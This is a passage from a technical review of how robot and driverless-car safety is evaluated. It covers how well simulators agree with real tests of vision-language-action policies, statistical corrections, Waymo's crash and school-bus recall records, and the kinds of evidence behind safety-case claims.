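Neither version explains the drop, but changes in the method could account for it. The conference version added a fifth policy, an early checkpoint of π0. It also states that the real robots ran the original policies, without the retraining used in simulation, while the preprint is unclear on this point. The conference version estimated uncertainty by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing random sets of rollouts from the results, with repeats, and recalculating the correlation for each set. Resampling adds noise to every policy's score,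 and noise usually lowers a correlation. Before resampling, the lowest correlation in any of the six scenes was 0.81, so the average was probably above 0.83. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator predicts less well than the preprint suggested.

Both figures are uncertain because so few policies were tested. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.83 across five policies has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.99. Similar results in six scenes make a chance result less likely, but all six scenes used the same five policies.

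PolaRiS still predicted real performance much better than LIBERO, the simulator used in most published attacks on VLAs. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of LIBERO rollouts, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. LIBERO had become too easy to reveal these differences, even after Jain and colleagues retrained every policy on its tasks.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that PolaRiS predicts the ranking of policies much better than how well they actually perform. In another experiment, they randomly changed the simulated friction and mass of the objects by up to 20%, and the arm controller's settings by up to 10%. Every policy did worse, but the correlation with real performance stayed at 0.76 or higher. A tester who looked only at the correlation could therefore miss an error in the physics that lowered every score.

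### Video models as simulators

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the physics engine with a video world model, which they trained to predict the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's movements. The policy receives a real starting image and chooses a movement, the model generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those. After 30 seconds, a vision-language model (GPT-4o) scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 5. The team used an earlier name for the system, WorldArena, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*.

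In one simulated test, eight policies ran from RoboArena's own starting images, for 4,186 rollouts. Their scores correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). The test took the equivalent of 100 hours on a single high-end processor.

The agreement was weaker when they counted only complete successes, and when another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the scoring. The table shows the Pearson correlations:

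| What the judge reported | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| Success or failure | 0.901 | 0.876 |

The 0-to-5 score works better partly because it compensates for the simulator's mistakes. Objects in the generated video sometimes disappear when the robot touches them. A policy that has reached the right object by then gets 3 or 4 points instead of being marked as a failure. This is fair for ranking policies, but the score doesn't show what would have happened next, so a policy that would have dropped a glass could score 4 because the glass vanished first.

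Jain and colleagues got worse results with Ctrl-World, an open-source video model that often invented events when the robot handled objects. Its MMRV was 0.23 in the conference version of their paper. They describe earlier results in narrower settings as promising, including Google DeepMind's test of its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on the video model Veo. RoboWorld's better result may come from its newer video model, its more lenient scoring or both.

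Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to move the starting scenes into places where real robots would be hard to test, such as a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these 746 edited scenes correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. The researchers take this as a sign that the method could test policies before deployment in such places.

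That conclusion doesn't follow, because no real robot attempted the tasks in a mine or a spacecraft. The result shows only that editing the background hardly changed the simulated ranking of policies. If dust and poor light in a real mine would change which policies do best, an accurate simulation of the mine should have correlated less with results from ordinary laboratories.

### Agreement under deliberate changes

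Robustness tests measure how a change affects a policy's performance, so a simulator used for them has to reproduce that effect. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested this directly with five policies (π0, π0-fast, π0.5 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T) on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones.

The study used three simulators: SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and *REALM* (2025), which its developers built to match the DROID robot and which offers 15 kinds of disturbance. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction or the objects themselves. For each kind of change, they ranked the policies in simulation and on the real robot. The table shows the Spearman correlations:

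| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as lighting or blur | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording of instructions changed, but did no better than chance when the appearance changed. In the real tests of appearance, the newer GR00T came first and π0-fast last, while VLA-Arena put them fourth and second. The other three policies were at most one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 20 and Spearman's rank correlation is $1-6\times20/120=0$. A developer who had validated VLA-Arena only with reworded instructions would not have known that its rankings were uninformative under altered lighting.

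These figures are coarse because they compare only five policies. Five policies can finish in only 120 orders, and a random order would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more 12% of the time. The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had 45 real rollouts per type of change, five on each of nine tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. If two policies are closer than that, the real test may have put them in the wrong order, and even a perfect simulator would then appear to make mistakes. The difference between 0.40 and 0.70 is therefore not firm evidence that REALM is better than SIMPLER. The study warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

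The researchers also altered REALM before testing it. Its original test of object positions moved only the surrounding clutter, so a policy could succeed by repeating a memorised movement. The researchers instead moved the object that the robot had to handle. The 0.9 in the table is for this harder version.

The simulators used different objects for the same task, which may explain why their results differed. To check this, the study replaced a banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. This supports the study's claim that the quality of the simulator matters more than the exact object. However, all six objects are long and thin, and a mug or a bag might have given a different result.

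### Do simulated disturbances do the right kind of damage?

A simulator could rank policies correctly and still be wrong about which disturbances cause them the most trouble. A developer would then fix the wrong weakness. *A Practical Recipe* checks this by rescaling each policy's results. If $S_d$ is the policy's success rate under disturbance $d$, its sensitivity to that disturbance is

$$I_d=\frac{S_{\max}-S_d}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

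where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are its success rates under the mildest and the most harmful disturbance. The mildest therefore always scores 0 and the most harmful 1. The table shows the averages over the five policies:

| What changed | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Positions of objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
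| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most and changes in appearance reduced it the least. REALM reproduced the whole order. In VLA-Arena, moving objects reduced performance the most for every policy, so a developer relying on it might have collected training data with more varied positions when the policies needed more varied objects.

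The rescaling removes the size of the effect, so a simulator can get a perfect result even when it is far too easy. Suppose a policy's real success rates under four disturbances are 60%, 50%, 40% and 20%, and its simulated rates are 90%, 88%, 86% and 82%. Both sets give sensitivities of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but under the worst disturbance the policy fails 80% of the time in reality and only 18% in simulation. The measure is therefore useful for deciding what to fix first, but not for deciding whether the policy is robust enough.

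The study concludes that simulators that rank policies well also tend to predict the pattern of damage correctly. This is plausible, but three simulators are too few to establish a trend.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically turns an ordinary video of a robot into a simulated scene, and uses it to compare six VLAs with the help of more than 8,500 human judgements. One of the simulated disturbances swaps red and blue in the image, which has no obvious counterpart in reality because no change of lighting would do it. The policies did worse under the disturbances, but their ranking stayed much the same. This stability is reassuring for someone choosing a policy, but the simulated conditions may all share the same error. For example, the system uses a language model to estimate the objects' physical properties from pictures, and a wrong guess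 about friction would affect every version of the scene.

None of these disturbances was an attack. An attacker searches for the most harmful pattern, and a pattern found in a simulator may depend on details of its graphics that a real camera would never record. Good agreement under altered lighting is therefore only indirect evidence that a simulator would predict the effect of an adversarial patch.

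### Why a little retraining helps

Some policies handle a simulator's unfamiliar graphics better than others, so their ranking in simulation partly reflects a skill that is irrelevant on a real robot. Lightly retraining the policies on simulated demonstrations reduces this effect.

In *A Practical Recipe*, retraining the policies for REALM improved the simulator's predictions overall. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, the MMRV halved from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Retraining did not always make the policies more successful. The π models, for example, got worse at stacking a cube.

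Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the simulator reproduced the pattern of damage less well than with no retraining. The researchers suggest that the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and no longer reacted to changes such as a reworded instruction. Jain and colleagues also found that a few hundred training steps improved the agreement but too many worsened it.

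The rise to 0.875 is encouraging but reflects small changes in the rankings. If one policy in a ranking of five moves two places, the correlation can change by 0.3, so two or three such moves across the four rankings would account for the whole rise. The researchers also compared the different amounts of retraining against the same real results, so anyone who adopts the best amount should check it with new real rollouts.

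Retraining also complicates attack tests, because the simulated policy then differs slightly from the one on the robot. A patch designed on the retrained copy may work less well on the original, or the original may have a weakness that retraining removed.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Even a perfect ranking doesn't give the failure rate of a single policy. Measuring that rate directly takes many real rollouts. NVIDIA calculates that it takes 1,030 to narrow the 95% confidence interval for a 90% success rate to between 88.0% and 91.8%. A tester who can't run that many can use a smaller number of real rollouts to measure the simulator's error, then subtract that error from the result of a large simulated test. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers use a version called prediction-powered inference.

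In an invented example, a tester draws 100 starting arrangements of the objects at random and runs the policy once in each, both on the robot and in simulation. The results are:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 69 | 21 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 9 |

The policy succeeds in 90 of 100 simulated rollouts and 70 of 100 real ones, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 20 percentage points. The tester then runs 2,000 more arrangements in simulation only, and the policy succeeds in 88% of them. Subtracting the 20-point error gives an estimate of 68% for the real success rate.

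In general, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the real rollout in arrangement $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $X_i$ be the same for the simulated rollout. With $n$ pairs and $M$ additional simulated results $X'_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}X'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-X_i)$$

The simulated terms cancel on average and leave the real success rate, however bad the simulator is. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 90% of the 100 paired arrangements and 88% of the others in the large test, which suggests that the paired arrangements were slightly easier than usual. The estimate is therefore 68%, two points below the 70% observed on the robot.

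Whether the correction saves any real rollouts depends on its variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{M}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-X)}{n}$$

The first term is tiny when $M$ is large. The second is small only if the robot and the simulator usually succeed and fail in the same arrangements. In the example, they agreed in 78 of 100 arrangements, and the margin of error was 8.4 percentage points. The 100 real rollouts alone would have given a margin of 9.0 points, so the 2,000 simulated rollouts improved precision about as much as 13 more real ones would have. If the robot and the simulator had agreed in 95 arrangements, with only the simulator succeeding in four and only the robot succeeding in one, the margin would have been 4.8 points, about the same as from 356 real rollouts alone.

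If real and simulated outcomes agree too rarely, the correction makes the estimate less precise than one based on the real rollouts alone. The tester can prevent this by giving the simulated results less weight. Let $c$ be the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes over the paired rollouts. With the best weight and a very large simulated test, the number of real rollouts needed falls by a fraction $c^2$. In the example, $c$ is 0.44, so the saving is at most 19%.

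This correlation is different from the ones that simulator studies report, which compare the average scores of several policies. If a simulator ignored the arrangement of the objects and marked rollouts as successes at random, at exactly the right rate for each policy, its correlation across policies would be 1 with enough rollouts. But $c$ would be 0, and the simulator would save no real rollouts. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 therefore doesn't show how much real testing it could replace in a correction like this one. To find that out, researchers would need to compare individual real and simulated rollouts from the same starting image.

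The correction also lets the tester retrain the policy used in simulation. The simulated result serves only as a prediction of the real one, so it can come from a modified copy of the policy, as long as every simulated rollout uses the same copy and the robot runs the original.

The method requires the paired arrangements to be a random sample of the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. If all the pairs come from one laboratory bench, the correction removes the simulator's error on that bench but may leave a different error in a kitchen. Estimating performance under attack requires separate pairs for the same reason, since a simulator that is 20 points too optimistic on ordinary tasks could be 60 points too optimistic, or too pessimistic, with an adversarial patch in view.

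Rare failures still take many real trials to measure. If the robot and the simulator agree in all 100 pairs, they could still disagree in up to about 3% of arrangements, at 95% confidence. A million simulated rollouts with no failures would not lower that 3%, because only real rollouts can reveal failures that the simulator never produces.

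## Records from vehicles and robots in public use

In public use, a system encounters weather, people and obstacles as often as they really occur, and it sometimes fails in ways that no tester thought to look for. But nobody controls the conditions, and a failure is recorded only if someone notices it. Driverless taxis in the United States are a good place to start because their operators must report crashes to a federal regulator, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

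### Crash rates per mile

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, if we count only chance variation in the 183 crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

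The human rate is an estimate, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Serious injuries are much rarer, so the results for single cities can be statistically weak. The table counts crashes in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The last column is the chance of seeing so few crashes if Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The counts and chances are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

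| Area | Driverless miles | Expected at the human rate | Recorded | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 32.6 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | about 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | about 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles figure is strong evidence. Across all five areas, there were three crashes where 58 were expected, a reduction of 95% with an interval of about 85% to 99%. Waymo leaves a crash out of this count if it can't get the police report in time. Three missing crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, so a few omissions would not change the conclusion.

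### A different comparison group

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that operators had filed with the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event did not count as a crash. They read the descriptions of the other 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them.

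Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Counting error alone gives an interval of about 60% to 75% for that reduction. The interval leaves out the uncertainty from the judgement about calling the police, which Teoh and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin result is based on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers in the study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so at that rate we would expect about two crashes over the Austin mileage, and one crash more or less would change Waymo's crash rate there by around half.

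The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. IIHS found a 35% reduction in crashes there, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the difference is that the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. The two also use different human drivers for comparison. IIHS used drivers from the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so IIHS is probably comparing Waymo's city-centre driving with human driving in easier conditions. For injury crashes across all cities, the two estimates are nearly the same, at 81% and 82%.

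Both comparisons use average drivers, who include drunk people and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving new cars with driver assistance. This suggests that newer cars explain very little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

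### What the federal reports count

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead asked what kind of crash occurs when there is one, which can be studied without mileage. The study could therefore cover every operator, with 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. The comparison with human drivers uses the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, the years for which national data on human crashes exist.

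Driverless cars differ most clearly from human drivers in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to being struck is 1, because every such crash has one of each. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one vehicle struck for every eight times they were hit from behind. Abrupt braking could also produce a low ratio, by causing other drivers to hit the car. That seems unlikely for Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers.

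Jang also found that the reports can mislead. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight, so using towing to measure severity would overstate the danger. The operators also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but a language model given the descriptions reached that conclusion in only seven. Jang attributes the difference to the operators' framing, though the model may have misread some descriptions.

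Until June 2025, operators had to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on a driveway. NHTSA then raised the reporting threshold, so a fall in reports after that date doesn't mean the cars drove better.

Different authorities can also count crashes in the same city differently. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Austin's own log had two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while the federal reports had somewhat fewer than two dozen. But the city's log also includes incidents without a collision, such as cars blocking traffic or ignoring police officers, and it reached 230 entries between 2023 and March 2026. Crash rates leave out such failures, including one that March, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the delay had no significant effect.

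### Stopped school buses

Waymo's best-documented failure in service involved school buses and caused no crashes. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow down for a bus and then drive past it while it was still signalling.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release dated August 20 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

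The cars had detected the bus, so a test of the detector alone would have found nothing wrong. The feature that made them drive on had not caused this problem before the release. A closed-loop test could have exposed the problem, but only if it included a bus that stayed stopped for long enough.

Waymo's monitoring picked up an event on September 22 that the company later identified as the first. In October, after a video from Atlanta showed a car driving around a bus, NHTSA opened an investigation. It reasoned that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. The Austin school district reviewed its bus camera footage and found 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. A later FOX 7 Austin report, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin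 ISD school buses at least 20 times*, says the bus drivers had not told the district's police about any of them. A district without bus cameras might therefore have counted no violations.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Some of Austin's 19 violations may therefore have had another cause, and the earliest may predate the faulty release.

### Did the fix hold?

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and said it believed the vehicles now did better around school buses than human drivers. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the update but doesn't describe the tests. According to Axios, the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. If those incidents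 are among the 19 violations recorded by November 14, they are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing the update then.

In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A short test can easily miss a fault that appears only occasionally. As a hypothetical example, suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 200 stopped buses. A test with 100 encounters would have a 61% chance of showing no failures, while a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would commit about five violations in that week.

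On January 12, 2026, a car failed for a different reason, a mistake by a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes how the car stopped correctly and asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. Tests of the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the software relied on a person's answer.

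In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

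The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them much rarer. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17, and it drove more than 110 million between then and the end of June 2026. If the number of violations per mile had stayed the same, about six in seven would have come after the fix. "Most" of the violations could mean 55%, which would be a large improvement, or 95%, which would be worse than before.

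Austin's figures suggest an improvement. The school district had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March, the Texas Tribune reports. If each violation led to one ticket, Waymo committed 19 violations in about the first 12 weeks of the school year and six in the next 16, so the weekly rate fell by about three quarters. The winter holidays account for some of that. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, but a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket, and schools close for the summer.

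The violations also show why an average human driver is an awkward standard for a fleet. A careless driver endangers the children on one route, while a bad software release can put the same fault into 3,067 cars within weeks. Once someone has found the fault, an update can remove it just as quickly.

### A record of many software versions

The 271.3 million miles behind Waymo's crash rate span several years and many releases. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At Waymo's average rate, a fleet driving 18 million miles would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes, and a release that doubled the crash rate would raise that to 0.4. In both cases, the most likely result is no serious-injury crash. Injury crashes of any severity would rise from about 12 to 24, which an analyst would probably notice, though perhaps only after the next release was on the road.

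A long crash record is therefore good evidence about a company's past releases as a group but weaker evidence about the version now in the cars. Waymo uses a separate approval process, not its crash record alone, to decide before each release whether it is safe enough, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

### Would anyone notice an attack?

NIST's list of real-world evasion cases includes no road signs. The school-bus violations were far more conspicuous than a doctored sign would be, and people still missed most of them until they searched the video. If a sticker hid a stop sign from a driverless car without causing a crash, the operator would have no crash to report. If the car did crash, the report might record only that it had failed to stop. Austin's log has the same weakness, since a category such as "ignored a police officer" records what the car did but not the cause.

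How much can we learn from a record with no attacks in it? Suppose that people make $N$ attempts, each succeeds with probability $s$, and someone recognises a successful attack for what it is with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the record stays empty is

$$(1-sq)^N$$

If attackers make 50 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, and investigators recognise 5% of successful attacks, the record has a 78% chance of being empty. It would also be empty if the cars resisted every attack or if nobody had tried one, so an empty record does little to show which of these happened. If investigators recognised half of all successful attacks, the chance of an empty record would fall to 8%, and an empty record would be fairly good evidence that attacks were rare or mostly failed.

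Operators are in the best position to raise $q$, because they hold the recordings. Waymo's monitoring identified the September 22 event without a citation or a complaint. A similar search for places where several cars missed the same sign could turn up doctored signs, along with faded ones and signs behind trees. Investigators would also need to keep the sign itself, because a photograph of stickers doesn't establish whether someone computed the pattern to fool a detector or put it there as decoration. Only a computed pattern would be evidence about the attacks in the laboratory studies.

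### Robots away from the road

NHTSA's reporting order applies to automated vehicles on public roads, so it does not cover a robot arm that drops a pan in a kitchen. A private register called The Machine Record collects incidents involving commercial robots of all kinds and links to its sources. It is useful for finding cases but unreliable for counting them. For example, its entry on the school-bus query is based on three press reports and dates the incident to the day NHTSA opened the query, so a reader who counted entries would treat a year of violations as one event in November 2026.

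A register of incidents also omits the number of tasks the robots attempted, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. For robots run by vision-language-action models, operators would have to log every rollout in homes and workplaces, including the uneventful ones, along with the software version. To show with 95% confidence that such a robot injures someone less than once in a million tasks, an operator would need about three million tasks without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots doing 50 tasks a day would take 60 days to complete them. If the operator replaced the policy after 30 days, it could restart the count or assume that the new version was at least as safe as the old one, which Waymo's August 2025 release gives reason to doubt.

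## Which safety claims each kind of evidence can support

Whether a test supports a safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose a company sells a kitchen robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, and wants to make one of these four claims about it:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What must be true for the evidence to apply in use |
|---|---|---|
| It resists a named attack | Real rollouts with physical copies of the attack, designed against the current policy, plus control rollouts without it | Attackers use that method and get no better results from it than the testers did |
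| It is safer than the previous version | Rollouts of both versions from the same starting positions, on the robot or in a simulator that ranks similar versions correctly | The tests weight situations and harms roughly as ordinary use does |
| It fails less than once in 1,000 hours | Several thousand hours of logged work in ordinary homes | Homes, tasks and software stay the same |
| No foreseeable disturbance makes it injure someone | An analysis of hazards, and physical limits that prevent injury whatever the policy does | The analysis leaves no hazard out, and the limits work |

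### Resisting a named attack

Digital tests can't support the first claim because they don't give the robot a chance to correct itself. Tests that use patches designed for another policy are little better as evidence, since a low success rate may show only that the patches transferred badly.

If the robot completes all 59 attacked rollouts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5%. But an attack method can produce many different patterns, and some work better than others. The 2018 sticker method fooled one production car when researchers built the stickers on Faster R-CNN, but never when they used YOLO v5. Testing the method's average performance therefore means running 59 different patches once each, since running one patch 59 times tests only that patch.

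The average may still understate the risk, because an attacker can buy the same robot, try many patches at home and keep the best one. Suppose that one patch in 100 works every time and the rest never do. A tester who tries 59 patches has a 55% chance of finding none that work, while an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The claim should therefore state how many attempts by an attacker it covers, and the tester should try at least that many patches.

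Scores for defences can also support a narrower claim than they seem to. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, rates 30 defences on speed, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of computing resources. A high score suggests that a defence is practical to install, but a robot using it could still fail.

### Safer than the previous version

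The second claim needs only a correct ranking, so it is the easiest to support with simulation. Running both versions from the same starting positions removes much of the noise. In an invented example, the two versions have the same outcome in 180 of 200 paired rollouts. Of the other 20, the new version alone succeeds in 15 and the old version alone succeeds in five. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time.

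A higher success rate is good evidence that the new version completes more tasks, but it may not be safer. A robot that finishes faster by swinging a knife past someone is more dangerous than one that gives up and leaves the knife on the table, even though only the first completes the task. The tester has to score the harm in each rollout, including the successful ones.

A simulator that correctly ranked the policies in the validation studies could still misrank two versions of one policy, because successive versions usually differ less in performance than those policies did.

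An overall improvement can also hide a new fault, as Waymo's school-bus failures illustrate. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, evaluates risk for the whole system, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard strongly recommends adding up the separate risks. Under that approach, a kitchen robot that breaks far fewer plates but occasionally leaves a gas ring on might count as safer or less safe, depending on how the developer weights a broken plate against a fire. A developer who claims that a system is safer should give those weights or state that no serious hazard has become more likely.

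### Less than one failure in 1,000 hours

The third claim requires a record of the robot's hours as well as its failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, a developer needs about 3,000 hours without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 hours, and two raise it to about 6,300. A developer who plans for 3,000 hours will therefore probably fail to support the claim in that time unless the robot is much better than claimed. Even a robot with a true rate of one failure in 3,000 hours has only a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure.

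The word "hours" needs a definition too. A robot that spends 90% of its time on its charger works for only 300 of those 3,000 hours. The same record could then support "less than once in 1,000 hours of ownership" but only "less than once in 100 hours of work".

Two robots running for 1,500 hours each would produce the required 3,000 hours, but from only two homes. A hundred robots running for 30 hours each would show much more about how the failure rate varies between homes, though less about wear. Simulated hours could add to the evidence only after the developer had corrected them using matched real hours.

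Attack success rates and searches for the worst case cannot support this claim by themselves, because they leave out how often each disturbance occurs.

### No foreseeable disturbance causes an injury

The fourth claim differs from the others because no number of successful rollouts could prove it, though a single injury would disprove it. Suppose a developer lists 15 kinds of disturbance, such as glare, clutter and a moved object, and tests each at five levels. There are 2,625 ways to combine two of them, which a simulator could cover in a day or so, but there are about 30 billion ways to combine all 15. Carmakers and their suppliers reached a similar conclusion about driving. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), their joint report *Safety First for Automated Driving* acknowledged that nobody can test every scenario and proposed extensive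 simulation as part of the answer.

"Foreseeable" also covers deliberate attacks. The scope of UL 4600, as reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, includes malicious physical acts among the human contributions to risk. Researchers have published printed patches that make robot arms fail, so a robot developer could hardly call such a patch unforeseeable. The fourth claim therefore includes a version of the first claim for every published attack.

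The best support for a safety claim comes from limits that don't depend on the policy. If a robot's motors are too weak to injure anyone by force, that remains true whatever the camera sees. But a weak arm can still spill boiling water, so the developer also has to restrict what the robot may hold. That restriction fails if it relies on the same camera to detect whether a kettle is hot. A thermometer in the gripper would remove the dependence on the camera.

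Simulation is still useful for finding hazards that a safety analysis missed. University of York guidance on collaborative robots, which work next to people, starts from such an analysis. Testers use the dangerous situations it identifies to decide what to monitor in the simulator and to measure how many of those situations their tests have covered. Under the guidance, testers should also provide for situations outside the scope of the analysis. High coverage supports a claim about the situations on the list, but whether the list is complete is still a matter of judgement.

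### How a safety case works

UL 4600 defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Each step of the argument has its own evidence. The case holds only under stated conditions, and a good one also lists what would void it. Most system-level standards for autonomous vehicles require something like a safety case, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

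Suppose that the kitchen robot's developer, who has tested it mainly in simulation, claims that it drops or breaks something in fewer than 5% of tasks in customers' homes. With invented numbers, the argument could run as follows:

1. In 50,000 simulated rollouts, the robot drops or breaks something 1% of the time.
2. The simulated kitchens, objects and tasks occur in the same proportions as in customers' homes.
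3. **In matching arrangements, the real failure rate is less than four percentage points above the simulated one.**
4. Therefore the robot drops or breaks something in fewer than 5% of tasks in customers' homes.

In step 3, the developer assumes that simulated results hold in homes. More simulated rollouts would make the 1% in step 1 more precise, but neither more rollouts nor photorealistic graphics would establish that assumption.

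To support step 3, the developer runs five tasks in each of 80 real homes, 400 in all, and reproduces each one in the simulator. The real robot drops something in 12 tasks and the simulated one in four, and the outcomes match in 390 tasks. The real drop rate is therefore two percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points if the tasks are independent. The gap could be as large as 3.5 points, which is still below four, so the argument holds.

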